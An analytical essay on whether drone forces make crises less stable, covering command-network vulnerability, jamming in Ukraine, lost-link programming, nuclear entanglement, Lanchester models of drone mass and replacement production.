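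In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) asks whether replacing people with machines will let states fight without human losses, or whether the logic of war will still require people to die. If a state can easily bear the loss of a thousand drones, destroying them will not persuade it to give up something it values. An enemy that wants to force a concession may then have to attack people, and the restraint that Lin-Greenberg's drone teams showed would no longer be a good guide to how the state attacked would respond.

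## Does it pay to strike the command network first?

Shooting down a thousand expendable drones may achieve little, but an enemy might stop all of them at once by cutting them off from the people and computers that direct them. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, a 2016 paper for the think tank CNAS, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that this gives both sides in a crisis a reason to strike first, a problem she calls the capability/vulnerability paradox.

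### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Networks make a force stronger but also give the enemy something new to attack. One of Schneider's examples is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile. The original had an advertised 50 percent chance of destroying its target. A digital upgrade raised this to between 72 and 99 percent and let headquarters send the radar targets that the radar had not found itself. Hackers could do little to the old radar because it had no network connection. The upgraded radar has software and outside connections that they could attack, and its crew may no longer know how to run it by hand.

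Schneider calls a force "digitally enabled" if it fights better with a network but can manage without one, and "digitally dependent" if it can't. In 2016 she thought that few if any countries were fully dependent, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way.

A weak state facing a stronger one that depends on its command network will probably lose unless it cripples that network, so it has a reason to attack early. The stronger state knows this and so has a reason to destroy the weaker state's weapons first, even if it would easily win a long war.

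Under the strike-threshold rule, one side's dependence on its network can give both sides a reason to strike first. Suppose each side loses 70 in a war if the networks survive, and nothing if it waits and no attack comes. If the weaker state attacks the stronger state's network first, the weaker state loses 40 and the stronger state loses 100. If the stronger state strikes first and destroys the weapons that threaten its network, each side loses 70. The weaker state's threshold is 40/70, or 57 percent, and the stronger state's is 70/100, or 70 percent. If neither side depended on a network, both thresholds would be 100 percent.

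The stronger state's incentive to strike first depends on whether doing so can protect its network. Bombs can destroy jammers and missile launchers, but they can't remove malware the enemy has already planted. If the stronger state would lose 100 whoever started the war, it would have no reason to attack out of fear for its network.

Schneider later named two conditions for the paradox: the force must depend heavily on the new capability, and its adversaries must be able to exploit the weakness this creates. The structure of the network affects the second condition. In *Article Review 137*, Grauer (2020) summarises her as arguing that crises are likely to be especially unstable when one or both sides rely on centralised information systems, and more stable when both use diffuse networks that can withstand targeted attacks.

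In the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider applied percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks stay connected or break up, to nuclear command networks. If 100 drones all communicate through one ground station, destroying the station disconnects every drone. If they instead have an average of four radio links each, placed at random, an attacker choosing targets at random has to destroy about three-quarters of the drones before the rest break up into small groups. An attacker who can identify the best-connected drones needs to destroy fewer. The diffuse network is more resilient but usually less efficient, because messages have to pass through several drones.

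### Have states gone to war over vulnerable networks?

Schneider's main historical comparison is with oil. Oil-burning engines made the Japanese navy powerful but dependent on imported fuel, and the American oil embargo of 1941 strongly influenced Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The case doesn't quite fit the paradox, though, because the United States had already cut off the oil, so Japan attacked more because its position would worsen the longer it waited than because it feared a sudden attack.

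In two later cases, attackers appear to have struck the network first. In 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a site in Syria, and Syria's fairly competent air defences did not react. CNAS cites reports that a cyberattack may have shut them down. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat, a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Western governments blamed Russia. Ukrainian forces kept fighting, and Starlink satellite terminals began to arrive within days. Both attackers had probably already decided to use force, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a vulnerable network makes war more likely.

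A set of wargames with 580 players came closer to testing this. The 2023 study *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which Schneider co-wrote, varied whether teams had a weakness in their own nuclear command system and whether they could hack the enemy's. Fear about their own weakness gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their ability to hack the enemy was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The games therefore supported the paradox's claim about the attacker's temptation better than its claim about the victim's fear. But people are exceptionally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, so fear might matter more when they are deciding whether to launch drones.

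In the games, vulnerable teams were also more inclined to automate or to delegate launch authority in advance. A state that worries about its drone network may do the same.

### What a drone force depends on

A pilot whose radio fails can still fly the aircraft, but a remotely controlled drone needs a working link. A networked uncrewed force gives its enemy several things to attack:

- **Radio links** carry video to the operator and commands back to the drone. An enemy can jam them by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequencies.
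- **Satellites** relay signals beyond the horizon. In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink offline for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was down along the entire front.
- **Positioning signals**, such as GPS, are very faint when they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. False signals can also lead a drone off course.
- **Data centres** combine information from many sensors. The US Air Force had 12 such centres in 2015, each of which processed the output of more than 50 surveillance flights a day.
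- **Operators** often work within a few kilometres of the front in Ukraine, and both armies hunt them.

Some dependencies are less obvious, such as the software that manages maintenance for the F-35 fighter. A US Navy test team broke into it without anyone noticing. CNAS warned that such an attack could ground a whole fleet if there were no manual backup.

An enemy may also prefer to leave the network running and corrupt its data. According to Texas National Security Review, Schneider warns that this danger grows as surveillance networks become more entangled with AI. A commander who loses contact with a drone knows something is wrong, but may not notice false data.

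### Jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how effective jamming can be against drones that depend on a link. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In 2025 they reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major cause, alongside technical faults and pilot error.

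Jamming also affects unpiloted weapons that need positioning signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the success rate of the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent after about six weeks, as Russia adapted its jamming.

Both armies have responded with fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable as they fly. Jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps full control until impact. Most had a range of about 10 to 20 km in 2025, although some could fly 40 km or more. The cable adds weight, can snag, and may help the enemy find the pilot.

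The other response is onboard targeting, which lets software steer the drone over the last stretch of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Ukrainian units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers are rough, since developers have an interest in good results and conditions vary along the front.

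RAND had seen a similar difference in a tabletop wargame that pitted American ground units against Russian ones. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, found that remotely operated combat vehicles had weaknesses that were easier to exploit than those of crewed or fully autonomous vehicles. The rules included jamming, so the result partly reflects the designers' assumptions about jamming.

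Cutting a command network's links to its drones achieves less if the drones can fight without contact. The table gives an invented example in which both sides depend equally on their networks. Each side loses 70 in a war if the networks survive. If every drone stops working without contact, whoever attacks the other's network first loses 30 less and the victim loses 30 more. If only some stop working, both changes are proportionally smaller. A side that waits loses nothing if no attack comes.

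| Share of each force that stops working without contact | *a* | *b* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 50 percent | 55 | 85 | 0.65 |
| 20 percent | 64 | 76 | 0.84 |
| 0 percent | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |

The onboard targeting used in Ukraine moves a force only part of the way down this table. A person still has to find the target and fly the drone towards it, so an attack that cut all contact before launch would leave most of these drones useless.

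Large militaries may also take a long time to move away from remote control. Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, used autonomous drones as a case study of the barriers that will slow the US military's adoption of AI.

Autonomous drones that run the same software also share its weaknesses. An enemy that finds one flaw in the software, or one kind of decoy that reliably fools it, may be able to defeat a thousand drones. An enemy that has secretly found such a flaw would have a reason to exploit it before the owner releases an update.

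### What should a drone do when it loses contact?

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do if its link fails (its lost-link behaviour). Of the four main options, the ones that give the enemy the least reason to cut the link also make it hardest for the owner to stop the drone.

| Lost-link behaviour | Enemy's incentive to cut links | Owner's use-it-or-lose-it pressure | Owner's ability to end a crisis |
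|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | High, since jamming clears the area | Fairly high, although the drones survive to fly again | Good, since the drones leave by themselves |
| Hold position | High, since the drones stop fighting and may be easy to hit | High | Good until fuel runs low |
| Finish the assigned task | Low once the drones have their orders, high before | Low after orders, high before | Poor, since attacks already ordered go ahead |
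| Attack within set limits | Low, and cutting links may itself trigger an attack | Low | Very poor, since the drones may start or continue fighting without an order |

Surveillance drones are often programmed to return to base if they lose their link, but this may not save them. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his team had jammed its link and used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

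A drone programmed to finish its task is hard to stop once it has an order. But most drones have no attack order before a war begins, so an enemy can disarm them by cutting their links in the opening minutes. To remove this incentive to strike first, the owner would have to authorise attacks before the war, either by assigning targets for the drones to strike if they lose contact or by letting them choose targets within set limits. This would be a conventional version of the pre-delegation that Horowitz worries about with nuclear weapons.

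Letting drones attack when they lose contact is dangerous because links often fail by accident. Suppose a state keeps 1,000 drones on patrol for a 30-day crisis, and each loses contact by accident once every 100 days on average. That makes about 300 accidental losses. If one in a thousand leads to a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one such attack is about 26 percent. A network-wide failure like the Starlink outage would be worse, because many drones would lose contact at once and the state might mistake the failure for an attack.

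The US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy restricted some of these behaviours. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it was not to select and attack targets that a person had not already chosen. This reduces the risk of accidental war, but also lets an enemy estimate how much it could gain by jamming.

A government could keep its lost-link settings secret. According to Grauer, Horowitz argued in 2019 that uncertainty about how an adversary's autonomous weapons are programmed to respond could make states less keen to strike first. Similarly, each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government, so an enemy cannot count on escaping retaliation by killing the leadership.

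Secrecy works less well if the owner doesn't know what the drones will do either. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, developers can't make such machines' reactions to new situations completely predictable. An attacker who doubts that jamming will stop a swarm might hold back, or might enlarge the opening attack by bombing the drones' depots as well.

The owner could also require drones to receive a fresh permission signal every hour and to return home without it. A government that agreed to a ceasefire could then stop its forces within an hour by withholding the signal, but an enemy could also send them home by jamming it. If the drones keep fighting until they receive a recall signal, jamming cannot send them home, but it can prevent their owner from recalling them. An attacker that may soon want a ceasefire therefore has a reason to leave some links intact.

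As a crisis develops, a military can change what its drones do when they lose contact. They could return to base during peacetime patrols and finish their tasks during a war. The switch between these settings might then be the most dangerous moment, because the enemy would have a reason to jam the network before it happens. Fibre-optic control avoids most of this dilemma because it resists jamming and lets the pilot stop the attack, but it works only over fairly short distances.

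### Central or local command?

Armies face a similar choice about how far to centralise human command. Large headquarters are vulnerable, and Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". Yet AI can tempt commanders to direct everything from the centre, because it lets them follow many more units at once.

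RAND's 2026 report on AI and future warfare concludes that neither fully centralized nor fully decentralized command is likely to win out. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report expects "mission command" to persist, with senior leaders setting the goals and local units deciding how to reach them. AI can help both headquarters and frontline units think faster, but each still knows things the other doesn't. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mission command, cyber resilience, mass and deception.

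If RAND is right, the most efficient forces may also be less tempting targets, since units that are used to deciding for themselves can keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters. But the argument depends on units having information of their own, and a drone that can see only a few hundred metres has much less information about the battle than an infantry company.

According to the RAND report, AI should also help defenders in cyberspace by writing code with fewer vulnerabilities. This would weaken an assumption Schneider made in 2016, that attackers have the advantage there and that a force therefore can't be both highly networked and hard to hack. But the AI systems that protect a network can also become targets, and an enemy that took control of one might gain access to everything it guards.

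Local command also carries risks in a crisis. *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (Military Times, 2025) describes a separate RAND study of what would happen if China's traditionally centralised military adopted mission command. According to the study, the change would make Chinese forces more resistant to American attacks on their command centres. That would reduce the reward for striking those centres first. But RAND also warned that it could lead to more aggressive and uncoordinated behaviour in a crisis. People can at least recognise that a situation has changed and hold back. It is much harder to program a drone that has lost contact to do the same.

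### When nuclear and conventional forces share a network

An attack on a command network is most dangerous when nuclear forces use the same network. Acton (2018), *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examines this problem. Many of the satellites, radars and communication systems that support conventional operations also warn of nuclear attacks or carry nuclear orders.

Acton describes three ways a conventional attack on these shared systems could lead to nuclear war. The first is ordinary crisis instability, in which the victim feels pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim mistakes the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. The third is the "damage-limitation window". A state that plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war, for example by destroying enemy missiles before launch or intercepting them in flight,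 needs sensors and communications to do it. If it is losing those systems, it may feel that it has to act while it still can.

In the strike-threshold rule, misinterpreted warning raises *p*, the victim's estimate of the chance of an enemy attack, while the other two mechanisms make the victim expect to lose more by waiting. All three can operate even if the attacker does not intend to use nuclear weapons.

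Acton's main example is American early-warning satellites, which Russia or China would have strong reasons to attack in a conventional war because they help to intercept non-nuclear missiles. Even limited attacks could leave the United States less able to detect a nuclear launch. Hacking is also dangerous because a victim who finds an intruder in the system may be unable to tell whether it is there to spy or to destroy. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) likewise consider the risk to satellites especially serious when nuclear and conventional warning systems are mixed.

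Autonomous weapons could make such mistakes easier. A drone that homes in on radar signals, like the Harpy, cannot distinguish an air-defence radar from one that serves a nuclear warning system unless its owner has programmed it to do so. If the drone loses contact with its operators, they cannot correct an outdated target list.

Kroenig and Massa, writing for the Atlantic Council (2021), question whether entanglement is likely to cause inadvertent nuclear war. A leader who wrongly suspects a nuclear attack still has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, since striking first would invite retaliation. A state with submarines hidden at sea can also lose a radar without losing its ability to retaliate.

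The historical record partly supports the sceptics. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that nuclear and conventional systems already shared locations during the Cold War. According to Grauer, Caitlin Talmadge found that Cold War technologies, including those for attacking command systems, rarely created incentives to escalate on their own. They were more likely to speed up escalation that had political or military causes. But the superpowers never fought a large conventional war against each other, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to losing their early-warning systems in one.

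A partial test came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir and, days later, targeted another near Orsk. Russia's published nuclear policy already listed attacks on sites critical to its nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. American officials were concerned enough to complain to Ukraine, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The case is reassuring about a limited attack by a country without nuclear weapons. Russia would have had more reason to fear a nuclear strike if American missiles had hit the same radars during a war with the United States.

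If nuclear and conventional forces share a network, that might discourage attacks on it. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, asks whether this entanglement promotes stability through interdependence or could lead to inadvertent nuclear war. An attacker might leave a satellite alone if it knows the satellite supports nuclear forces, but governments often keep that secret.

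Acton thinks governments should start with steps they can take alone, particularly making sure that military planners consider these risks before a war. A state could, for example, forbid attacks on certain radars and satellites unless its political leaders approve. It would then have to write the same restriction into the software of every weapon that might lose contact.

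## Can cheap forces be replaced fast enough to blunt a disarming strike?

A disarming strike gains the attacker little if the victim can soon replace its losses from reserves or new production, which military planners call reconstitution. Drones look well suited to reconstitution because factories can make small ones by the thousand, while a crewed fighter takes years to deliver.

Destroying replaceable weapons weakens a state only until it replaces them. The strike succeeds if the attacker can do something lasting, such as landing an army, before the replacements arrive. A state that can rebuild its force in a month is therefore well protected against an enemy that needs two months to win, but not against one that needs a week.

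Timely replacement raises the strike threshold, much as drones that can fight without contact do. If each side can replace half of its losses in time, a first strike shifts only 15 units of the cost of war from the attacker to the victim instead of 30, and the threshold rises from the baseline of 40 percent to 65 percent.

### Reserves and new production

A defender can replace lost drones from reserves within days, but once those run out it has to rely on factories, which are slower but can keep producing. Suppose an attacker destroys 1,000 drones and lands troops on the seventh day, and the defender needs 600 drones back by then. Its factories make 50 a day, and each drone takes three days to reach the front. Only 200 new drones will arrive in time, so the other 400 have to come from reserves. If the landing came on the thirtieth day, the factories could deliver 1,350 and the defender would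 need no reserves.

Reserves help only if they survive the first strike, so their owner has to disperse them as carefully as the drones in service. They also go out of date. In Ukraine, both armies keep changing their radio frequencies and software to get around jamming, so a drone stored for a year may be useless. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, recommends a "production mindset" instead of a stockpiling one. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew a similar lesson from Ukraine, emphasising the ability to adapt over any one type of drone.

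Larger autonomous aircraft may last better in storage. According to ScienceBlog, RAND researchers think states could treat them more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally, because pilots don't need to train on them.

### 300 superior aircraft against 950 cheap ones

An example in RAND's January 2026 report on AI and future warfare, by Burdette and six colleagues, shows how much a few replacements might matter. One side has 300 excellent aircraft, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft, while the other has 950 cheaper ones. In RAND's model, the cheaper force wins.

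The model is Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let *r* and *g* be the number of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys in a given time. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

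*dR/dt* = −*gG* and *dG/dt* = −*rR*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, only red can win. Each side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but green's units are three times as effective. Red wins, and the formula implies that half of its units survive.

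In RAND's example, the superior force has 300 aircraft and a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap force has 950 aircraft and a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins with about 304 aircraft left. But if a first strike destroys a tenth of the cheap force, the remaining 855 aircraft have a strength of 731,025, and the superior force wins with about 94 left. The two sides are equal when the cheap force has 900 aircraft, so it must replace at least 46 of the 95 it lost to win.

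Those replacements have to arrive before the battle. If they arrive after the enemy has destroyed the other 855, they face the surviving 94 superior aircraft alone, and the cheap side needs about 280 replacements to win.

The cheap side can probably afford reserves. ScienceBlog reports a RAND estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. If those prices apply to the example, 950 cheap aircraft cost about as much as 202 superior ones. A side that matched its enemy's spending on 300 superior aircraft could buy 1,410 cheap ones, so it could lose 460 of them, almost a third, in a first strike and still win.

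The ninefold advantage is RAND researchers' rough estimate of the edge Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. They think this is probably about as large an advantage as any side can get against a sophisticated rival. If so, outnumbering the enemy three to one would usually be enough to offset it.

*Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, China's official military newspaper, that also uses the square law to argue for large drone swarms. The article adds that winning this way depends on cost control, mass production and logistics.

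### How far to trust the square law

ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper swarm wins "every time" is true only if the assumptions of Lanchester's law hold. The main ones, described in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), are that both forces are exposed to each other, every unit can aim at the enemy, and neither side receives reinforcements. The law also treats each unit's effectiveness as fixed and leaves out chance.

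A force of 950 aircraft spread over many bases may not be able to reach the battle together. Short-range weapons can also waste a numerical advantage. In simulations of one swarm defending against another, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the defenders' weapons needed a minimum range to be effective. Below it, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger.

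If units fight one-on-one or fire without aiming at particular targets, Lanchester's linear law may fit better. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that doubling a force's numbers then helps no more than doubling its effectiveness. The superior force would score 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950, and win easily. Even the 1,410 aircraft that the same money could buy would lose.

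The square law raises each side's numbers to the power of 2, and the linear law raises them to the power of 1. In RAND's example, the cheap force wins only if the power is above about 1.9. If it spends as much as its enemy, a power of about 1.4 is enough. Air combat in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific and Korea did not follow the square law, and massing aircraft brought no clear tactical advantage. This is a serious problem for RAND's example, which is about aircraft. Autonomous aircraft that share targets might concentrate their fire better than human pilots did, but two large fleets of them have never fought each other.

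The example therefore shows how a small loss can matter between evenly matched forces, but it is less useful as a forecast. If the cheap side had 1,200 aircraft, it could lose almost 300 under the square law before replacements affected the result.

### How quickly can states build replacements?

Ukraine has the highest published drone output. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that it was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Most are small and short-range. Ukraine made about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

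Orders can grow faster than deliveries even in a country with years of practice. In October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 but had received about 3.7 times as many (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

The best-known Russian figures are older and probably understate current output. President Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's production of Shahed-type long-range attack drones at about 2,700 a month. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and one of Ukraine's is to attract foreign money.

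China does not publish how many military drones it makes. It could probably make more than any other country, since one Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's commercial drones. But an army would still need warheads, secure radios and trained operators before it could fight with camera drones.

The table compares how long it would take to build 45 aircraft, roughly the number of replacements the cheap force needs in RAND's example. It treats annual and monthly production figures as steady rates.

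| Type | Approximate rate | Time to build 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones of all kinds | 27,000 a day | 2 minutes |
| Ukrainian long-range drones | 300 a day | 4 hours |
| Russian Shahed-type drones (2025) | 90 a day | 12 hours |
| US jet-powered combat drones (planned) | 80 a year | 7 months |
| US crewed fighters | 150 a year | 4 months |

The fourth row comes from the US Air Force's plan for 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). These are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The rate reflects planned purchases, so factories might build faster in a war. The crewed fighters would take much longer than four months if the air force had not already ordered them, because the wait from order to delivery is two to three years, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat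 Aircraft Program*.

The cheap aircraft in RAND's example are much more like these uncrewed jets than like quadcopters. Ukraine's millions of small drones are therefore good evidence that a state can quickly rebuild a force for fighting near a front line, but weak evidence that it could rebuild an air force as quickly. Some crewed aircraft are practically irreplaceable, such as the E-3 radar plane that Iran damaged in March 2026. Boeing stopped making E-3s in the early 1990s.

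### Replicator and its successors

The United States has tried to buy expendable drones in large numbers since August 2023, when Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator. The program was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, mainly to offset China's larger forces. By most accounts it delivered hundreds. Its prospects were already in doubt when the administration changed, as Robertson (2025) reported in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. Later in 2025 the Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

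The main successor for small attack drones is the Drone Dominance Program. Soldiers test manufacturers' drones in competitive trials called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon buys from the winners. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones from the first trial, plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the second, and aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the military had accepted only a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more.

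Even the final goal equals about a week of Ukraine's current production. The comparison is a little unfair, because Ukraine is at war and the United States is not, but it suggests how far American industry would have to expand in a war of that kind.

Totals can also be misleading about what a military has bought. In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year. About 24,000 were for shooting down or disabling drones, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

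Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. In a memo, its planners set 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will need legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress does not pass it.

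RAND drone specialists Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, are fairly optimistic that large numbers of cheap, adaptable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. That depends on the drones being available when needed, and the record since 2023 shows how slowly a peacetime bureaucracy can turn a plan into deliveries.

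### Can an enemy stop the replacements?

If a state can easily replace its drones, its enemy has more reason to attack the factories, but bombing them may not cut production quickly. Allied bombers attacked German aircraft plants heavily in 1943 and 1944, yet Germany dispersed production and built about 40,000 aircraft in 1944, up from about 25,000 the year before. The German air force still collapsed because it ran short of fuel and trained pilots. Autonomous drones would avoid the pilot shortage, but a state that relied on remotely controlled drones could still run short of operators.

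Ukraine has repeatedly attacked the Yelabuga plant where Russia makes Shahed-type drones, more than 1,000 km from the Ukrainian border, but Russian output still rose. Ukraine's own production is spread across hundreds of companies, many in small workshops that are hard to find.

But these workshops mostly assemble parts made elsewhere, and a few suppliers may be easier to stop than hundreds of workshops. Drones need batteries, chips, cameras and motors, and the motors need strong magnets. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and about 90 percent of its rare-earth magnets. Both Ukraine and Russia have relied heavily on Chinese parts.

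China has already shown that it can cut off parts for American drones without attacking anything. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and told customers it would ration batteries to one per drone for several months. In a war with China, the United States would probably lose access to such parts on the first day, just when it needed to replace its losses. According to Harper, officials said the drones in the second Gauntlet came from a supply chain more closely tied to American industry, but that does not mean every part was American.

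Stockpiling parts is a partial solution. Batteries and motors do not become obsolete as fast as complete drones, so a state could store them and build drones with current software and radios when needed. An island such as Taiwan would have few other options under a blockade.

Attacks on industry can also widen a war. A state that can replace its drones may make a strike on its airfields less attractive but give its enemy a reason to bomb its cities, since drone workshops may be in residential districts. Chip and battery plants may also supply civilians.

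### Could fast replacement help the attacker?

An attacker can replace its drones too, and it chooses when the war begins. If it makes an extra 50 drones a day for 100 days beforehand, it starts with 5,000 more. It can then use up its best weapons in the first strike and launch a second wave before the defender's factories have expanded. The defender can avoid this only by keeping large reserves in peacetime or by noticing the build-up early enough to match it.

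Fast replacement on both sides can also make a war longer. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have each lost enormous numbers of drones without either running out. In the strike-threshold rule, expecting a longer war raises the expected losses from fighting, whichever side starts it. Suppose those losses double from 40 to 80 for a side that strikes first and from 100 to 200 for a side that is struck first, while the loss from waiting without being attacked stays at 10. The threshold then rises only from 33 to 37 percent. The deterrent effect is therefore small, but any war that still occurs does twice the damage.

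An attacker may also expect a short war. Russian leaders expected a quick victory in 2022, before Ukraine had built most of its drone industry. Factories that can expand during a war do little to deter a government that expects to win before they expand. Reserves that can fight in the first week are more likely to deter it, provided it knows about them.

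## Can defensive drones deter an attack without looking like preparation for one?

A government's drones can deter an attack only if its rival knows about them, but the rival may then suspect the government of planning an attack itself. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's measures to protect itself make others less secure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often lack such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary feared that the fleet would let the German army conquer Britain.

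### Jervis's four cases

Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends on two things. One is the offence-defence balance, which is roughly how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a given defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a common definition under which the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences. The other is distinguishability, or how far an observer can tell weapons meant for defence from weapons meant for attack. Together they give four cases:

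| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. States that only want safety arm like aggressors and may strike first. | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly secure at once. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Defenders get some warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

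Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right case, because fortifications helped defenders but their armies could also attack. Europe before 1914 was closer to the top left, largely because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. He argued that if they had understood the weapons of the time, they would have been in the bottom right. A state's fears therefore depend on its leaders' beliefs about new weapons, which can be badly wrong.

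The offence-defence balance differs from the first-strike advantage. A drone force might defend a coast very well and still be easy to destroy in its depots, which would give an attacker a strong reason to strike first.

No simple test separates offensive from defensive weapons. During the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, even though such missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for enemy aircraft to come to them. Fortifications can also help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer help them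 and would change their policies.

Jervis still thought that some features of a weapon help show whether it is suited to attack or defence. Weapons that cannot move, have a short range or work well only on home territory are mostly useful for defence. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

### What can an observer see?

An observer can learn a lot about a drone from the outside. Its size, engine and fuel tank limit its range and payload. Satellite images can often show whether it needs a runway or a fixed launcher, and whether its owner keeps it near a border.

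Observers can't see a drone's software from the outside. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomous and remotely controlled weapons may look identical and may differ only in a box that an operator ticks on a screen. Software can also determine where a drone may fly, what it may attack and what it does without orders. An update could turn a drone that attacks only landing craft near its owner's beaches into one that attacks any ship leaving a foreign port. Altmann and Sauer add that some automatic defences already make it hard to separate defence from attack, because they can shoot back at the source of incoming fire, which might be across a border.

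But a rival doesn't need to know what software a drone runs if the drone cannot reach anything the rival cares about. A software update cannot make a battery-powered drone with a range of 10 km fly 170 km. The software matters much more for a drone that can fly 1,000 km, since the same aircraft could wait for an invasion fleet or attack an air base.

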